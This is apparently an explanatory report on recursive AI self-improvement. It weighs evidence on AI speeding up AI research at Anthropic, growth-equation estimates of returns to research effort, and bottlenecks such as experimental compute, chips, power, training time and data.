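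METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of the leading explanations from earlier in the year. After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd thought the jump in Anthropic's scores was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. Both guesses were reasonable with only one model to go on, but they look weaker given METR's finding and now that later models have stayed on the faster trend.

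Training runs are not the only use of compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overlooked the compute used to test ideas. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is no use without ideas to test. Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to

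labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where "compute" means experimental compute, and "labour" includes the work of both people and AI.

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. If experimental compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But the company now has twice as many ideas ready to test, so it has good reason to double its experimental compute too. This multiplies progress by another 2^0.45, or about 1.37, and together the two changes double the pace. This calculation attributes 55% of the speedup to AI and 45% to compute.

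When Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, AI's share falls to 44% and compute accounts for the other 36%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives these figures and some of the staff quotes Tadepalli uses to support it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were limited only by ideas and compute, "no longer bottlenecked on code".

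The argument depends on what extra compute costs. Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit costs the same as the last, but concedes that this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers. If the price rose steeply, the company would have less reason to expand its experiments, and AI would get more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling.

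Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into research, but AI's share would reach 80% this way only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe because the company presumably reviews its compute constantly. METR's figure could also hold under a different formula, if labour mattered far more than compute, say in a ratio of 90 to 10. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which would be a strange choice if compute contributed so little.

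The weakest point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental compute from what a sensible company would do, without showing that it happened. Anthropic has since proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, and has released a snapshot of its own figures. A series of such figures going back to early 2025 could show whether experimental compute began to grow faster at about the time the models began to improve faster.

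METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made ideas so easy to implement, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor much of the extra compute. One could therefore fairly credit AI with both when asking what would have happened without it, but should count only the labour when asking what AI can do with a fixed supply of chips. The second question matters more for an intelligence explosion, in which AI labour is supposed to grow much faster than anyone can build chip factories.

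### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra notes that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

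Better methods need both labour and experimental compute. If these matter about equally and only labour speeds up, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in methods, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to improve methods two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. For this reason, Cotra's best guess for the labour speedup in late 2026 is about 10 times, though it is very uncertain.

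Cotra notes that this fits surprisingly well with the Slack polls, in which staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gave those polls so little weight. The squaring step also assumes that experimental compute did not start to grow faster. If Tadepalli is right that compute grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only two to three times as fast to produce the same progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The doubling is therefore consistent with AI being anything from a very good assistant to a tool that has transformed the job.

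Either way, the result was well above what some informed observers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people should not have been so surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted much of the detail on this point too. Tadepalli agrees that experimental compute is no obvious bottleneck, but attributes this to Anthropic's ability to add more of it. If so, the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep getting more chips for its experiments.

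## When self-improvement would accelerate and when it would fade

The second premise is that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. The simplest way to test this is to assume at first that only the supply of ideas can hold research back.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why the explosion that Good expected may not follow. Each improvement adds research labour, which brings the next improvement closer, but it also uses up an idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Chan and colleagues note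 that older fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have likewise needed many more researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate.

When a machine designs a better machine, research labour grows, but so does the difficulty of further improvement. Good's argument doesn't establish which grows faster.

### The growth equation

Most models of this race start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI as

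dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate or hinder each other's work. The exponent β is how fast new ideas get harder to find.

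Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or how fast A is rising relative to its current level:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If a company never hired anyone and had no help from AI, E would stay the same while A^β kept rising, so growth would slow. If β were 1, for example, the growth rate would halve every time A doubled.

Full automation changes E. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. E is then proportional to A, and putting A in its place gives

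growth rate ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains the ratio, r, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. Under full automation, the same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates because this increase is larger than the doubling of effort that produced it.

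If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient. That gain adds fewer researchers than it took to achieve, so progress fades. When r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel out and A keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate.

### A loop that accelerates and a loop that fades

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks.

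For the opposite case, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so λ − β is −0.3. Each doubling then takes 2^0.3 (about 1.23) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if λ − β = 0.39 | Months it takes if λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

In the fading case, software still becomes 512 times as efficient, but it takes nearly nine years instead of 17 months.

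In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, at which point A reaches infinity, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months and a hundred times as fast less than two months later. Real progress would fall below this curve before the end because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. This makes the first year or so of the curve much more believable than the last few weeks.

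The 17 months begin at full automation, whenever that comes. The example also assumes that research starts out at its recent pace, although full automation would bring a huge increase in labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's models.

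A fading loop could therefore still begin with a burst. If millions of AI researchers joined a staff of thousands, E and the pace of progress would both jump, whatever the value of r. That value determines whether the pace then keeps rising or falls back.

How quickly it rises depends on λ − β, and here the example is less reliable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months.

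### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast research effort and software efficiency have grown. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision (recognising what is in images), reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. They then estimated r with Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1.

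Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight because that is its approximate share of the research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

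In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated r to be between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2 for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.83 for computer chess. Tadepalli compares these results and adds a new estimate of 1.07.

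| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
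| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which makes acceleration after full automation quite plausible. But chess, the field with the best data, has the lowest estimate. Chess programs have ratings that record their progress over time, while for language models Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate. The estimates are also not fully independent, because most use a version of the same equation, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

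### Why r may be higher or lower

The count of papers misses ideas that come from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a way of linking the layers of a neural network. Language models use it, but it owes a great deal to work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would not fix the count, because most have nothing to do with language models. The true r is lower than the estimate if the missing research grew faster than the counted research, and higher if it grew more slowly.

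Ho and Whitfill think the error probably makes the OpenAI-based estimate of r too low. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise r.

Most estimates also cover only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They leave out gains from post-training and from better software around the model, which is another reason r may be higher.

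The main reason to think r is lower is that compute grew very quickly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, software progress might be closer to the lower figure.

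They also reply that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because the companies expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, companies would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, and researchers, human or AI, might then find gains that nobody has had much reason to seek.

All of these estimates apply Jones's equation far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. The number of researchers and productivity usually grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have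 to wait for experiments to finish.

### More AI researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, a better AI system counts as a larger number of AI researchers. Ord therefore says it describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

The step from A to E is exact only if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to run a model of a given ability. But most estimates of r use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to make one. More efficient training gives a company a smarter model from the same chips, and it is unclear how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the two rise in proportion, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

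The equation could be wrong in either direction. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case the equation undervalues capability gains. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence is the right thing to measure.

Tadepalli tries to solve the problem by modelling efficiency and capability separately. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In the new model, efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI has already taken over, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for self-improvement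 to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, and dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon and gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

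Since both figures are very uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If efficiency is also the weaker condition in practice, companies could settle much of the question by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models falls at a fixed level of ability.

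Even the 1.07 estimate may be slightly too high, because Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI suggest that compute grew faster than staff, so including compute would probably push the estimate below 1.

There is some direct evidence that more AI labour is not always a good substitute for better AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents apparently found the easy ideas but could not find the harder ones. A more capable model might find them, so this is mainly evidence against an intelligence explosion that relies on more copies of the same system.

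### How strong the loop is now

The condition that r be above 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They use elasticities, a standard tool in economics for measuring the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 1% more rain makes a crop grow 0.5% larger, the elasticity is 0.5. If the size of the crop in turn affects farmers' income, multiplying the two elasticities gives the effect of rain on income.

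In AI research, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop, and allowing for ideas getting harder to find, gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and put the last elasticity at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, the remaining elasticity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. For example,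 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

They estimate that the real gain has been about 9% per point, which is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made programmers faster. Over those 16 points, a 9% gain per point compounds to roughly the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview.

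Greenblatt's lower estimate of 1.6 times gives a gain of only 3% per point, and either figure covers only staff, one of several inputs to research. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because the estimates they list for algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had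 risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is most useful for tracking the loop over time, and much less reliable for judging whether self-improvement is accelerating in 2026.

The self-improvement loop can be too weak to sustain itself today even if r is above 1. Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency raise it by only about 48%, a little over half a doubling. r would then have to be about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself. As AI takes over more of the research, the r needed falls towards 1.

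### Fast progress without a runaway, and a runaway that ends

The threshold may not be visible in a graph of AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a separate model with the same kind of threshold. The model compares how much each improvement adds to later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes. This ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case.

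A company with a lot of compute and many researchers can progress very quickly even when this ratio is below 1, because the extra resources raise the pace without strengthening the loop. Progress could also look ordinary when the ratio is just above 1, because the gains compound slowly at first. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each new generation of models adds to research productivity and how much harder further progress has become, and do so over several generations.

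Measurements at a single company could also miss the threshold, because companies learn from each other. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at a competitor, and the same is true of the competitor's improvements. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two. In Burtsev's model, the industry can pass the threshold this way even if no single company does.

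Acceleration could still end after progress passes the threshold. Some methods can bring only limited gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, research can at most double its speed. In Burtsev's model, an acceleration ends when the ideas within one approach to AI run low, though a new kind of architecture could start another. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually because of physical limits, but it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

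For progress to become ten times as fast in their example, r has to stay above 1 while software becomes about 370 times as efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have already produced a larger gain, cutting the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But that took seven years, during which the number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew enormously.

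## What could slow or stop an intelligence explosion

The growth equation includes only ideas and the people or AI systems that look for them. AI research also needs chips for experiments, time for training runs, new data, and work that AI still does badly. If any of these stays scarce, progress can slow even when r is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers can produce ideas quickly, but a company still needs chips to test them. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, labour and compute are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

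A standard formula combines the two inputs, here with equal weights:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose experimental compute, K, stays at 1 while labour, L, grows without limit. If σ is about 0.83, ρ is −0.2, so L^ρ shrinks to zero and research effort levels off at (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives nearly the same figure, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeding up software progress about 30-fold.

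| σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

A year's progress would take six months at twice the present pace and less than two weeks at 32 times the present pace. The faster of these would easily be an intelligence explosion. Compute can therefore be a bottleneck in the economist's sense and still allow an explosion, unless σ is well below 1.

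Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what companies buy. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute replace each other easily. At that value, if researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

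But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

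The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. The companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

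How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends largely on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that some methods already predict results at large scale from very small runs, and that further research might improve them. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, and AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

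Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress after full automation, with compute held constant. Over one year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it was recently, and possibly more than ten times as fast. A 30-fold speed-up would require a major change in how AI works. Forethought doesn't trust the exact numbers, but the simulation shows that several years of progress could happen in one even if compute is limited.

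### Chips, electricity and money until 2030

Companies can also buy more compute, at least for now. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of that compute had typically been too high.

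This makes a shortage of compute for training look less likely to stop progress. It is much weaker evidence about a shortage of compute for experiments, since Anthropic may have needed a great many experiments to find those algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Electricity supply will grow far more slowly. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI accounts for most of the increase, so its electricity use could grow several-fold, but chips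 would still have to become far more efficient to sustain that growth in computing capacity. The agency also expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging.

Money could also run short, because AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue. Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy unless AI speeds up economic growth.

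Local opposition to data centres is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Compute will probably keep growing until 2030, but a doubling every seven months looks very hard to sustain. Slower growth would not rule out a software-driven explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. Slower growth would matter most if near-frontier experiments turn out to be essential, because companies could then no longer buy enough compute to get past that bottleneck, as Anthropic may have been able to do in 2026.

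### Training runs and Ord's theorem

Even a company with plenty of chips needs time to build a better model. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. It could be decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way of pre-training a model, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next one.

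Let T₁ be the time the first round takes, T₂ the second, and so on, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on be the gains in capability. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date, a singularity in the mathematical sense, if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

A singularity requires both that infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and that their total gain grows without limit. If the rounds take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gain in each round. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the times add up to about 101 years. A singularity then follows even if the gains shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, and so on.

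The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early example in 1985. Suppose AIs take over making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Suppose no round can take less than three months. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model takes about that long today, or longer.

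| Doubling of speed | Years until it is complete, with no minimum | Years until it is complete, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Fifth | 3.88 | 4 |
| Ninth | 3.99 | 5 |
| Twenty-ninth | Just under 4 | 10 |

With the minimum, speed eventually grows 16-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so speed no longer becomes infinite at four years, but the computers would still be about 500 million times as fast after ten years. In reality, other limits would stop this growth long before then. As Ord points out, each past doubling of chip performance has taken more labour and capital than the one before, and chips have physical limits.

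Companies may find ways to shorten each round of AI improvement. They can repeatedly improve a finished model through post-training, without starting a new training run. More efficient training also lets them reach a given capability sooner, although they may prefer to keep training for three months and get a better model. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson conclude that training time will slow progress but may not prevent an explosion.

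A true singularity would require the time each round of improvement takes to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting the software around itself while its model stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes.

Very fast growth without a singularity is the default. If each generation of AI takes three months and multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential. If the factor keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord expects progress to speed up while AI shortens the time between generations, then continue at a steady but much higher rate, and finally level off. The ceiling could be set by the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data,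 and need not be near the limits of intelligence itself.

None of these constraints makes an intelligence explosion safe. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances at the earlier pace.

### How many researchers can work at once

A minimum generation time would matter less if millions of AI researchers could achieve much more in each round. This depends on how well they can divide the work. The usual growth equation doesn't limit how many researchers can do useful work at once. Trammell (2026) adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

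Better tools raise this ceiling. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at the same time would be another. The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI research labour, the usual result holds, and an explosion happens whenever r is above 1.
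- If it rises more slowly than the labour supply but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems, including some in mathematics and the simulation of physical systems, need a long chain of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more of these chains side by side, but only faster chips or better methods can make a single chain finish sooner.

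AIs doing research also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. They have big advantages over people here, because a new copy already knows everything the original knows, and copies can share code and experiment logs without months of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

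Nobody has measured how many agents can usefully work on a research problem at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. The METR test in which agents nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending doesn't settle this, because agents that work for longer also run out of easy ideas.

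### Tasks that resist automation

Under Amdahl's law, research can go at most five times as fast if AI does 80% of the work, assuming that every task is strictly necessary. But researchers can often do more of one task and less of another. For instance, a team short of good experimental designs might run many mediocre experiments instead.

Tadepalli has a formula for the maximum amount of research when AI labour is unlimited but some tasks still need people:

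maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of research people can do alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if every task is essential (σ = 0) | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
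| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

These are upper limits, and real research would fall far below them because AI labour and experimental compute are limited. But they show that a few tasks that are hard to automate need not stop an intelligence explosion if their share keeps shrinking. In that case, the speed of automation matters more than whether it ever reaches 100%.

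Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of several sectors, in which progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough. The six-year result depends on the assumption that capability can grow without limit, so Ord's point about generation times applies here too.

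Some research tasks may stay hard to automate, which could slow an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. At that rate, two doublings would take AI from doing 80% of the tasks to about 97%. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but a decision to abandon a line of research may take a person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. METR's test tasks also have clear measures of success, whereas the work people still do at Anthropic and OpenAI is largely choosing problems and judging results. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

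### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People can write more examples for models to learn from, but this will be much harder once a model is better than they are.

AI companies increasingly let models produce their own training data by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and quickly find out whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

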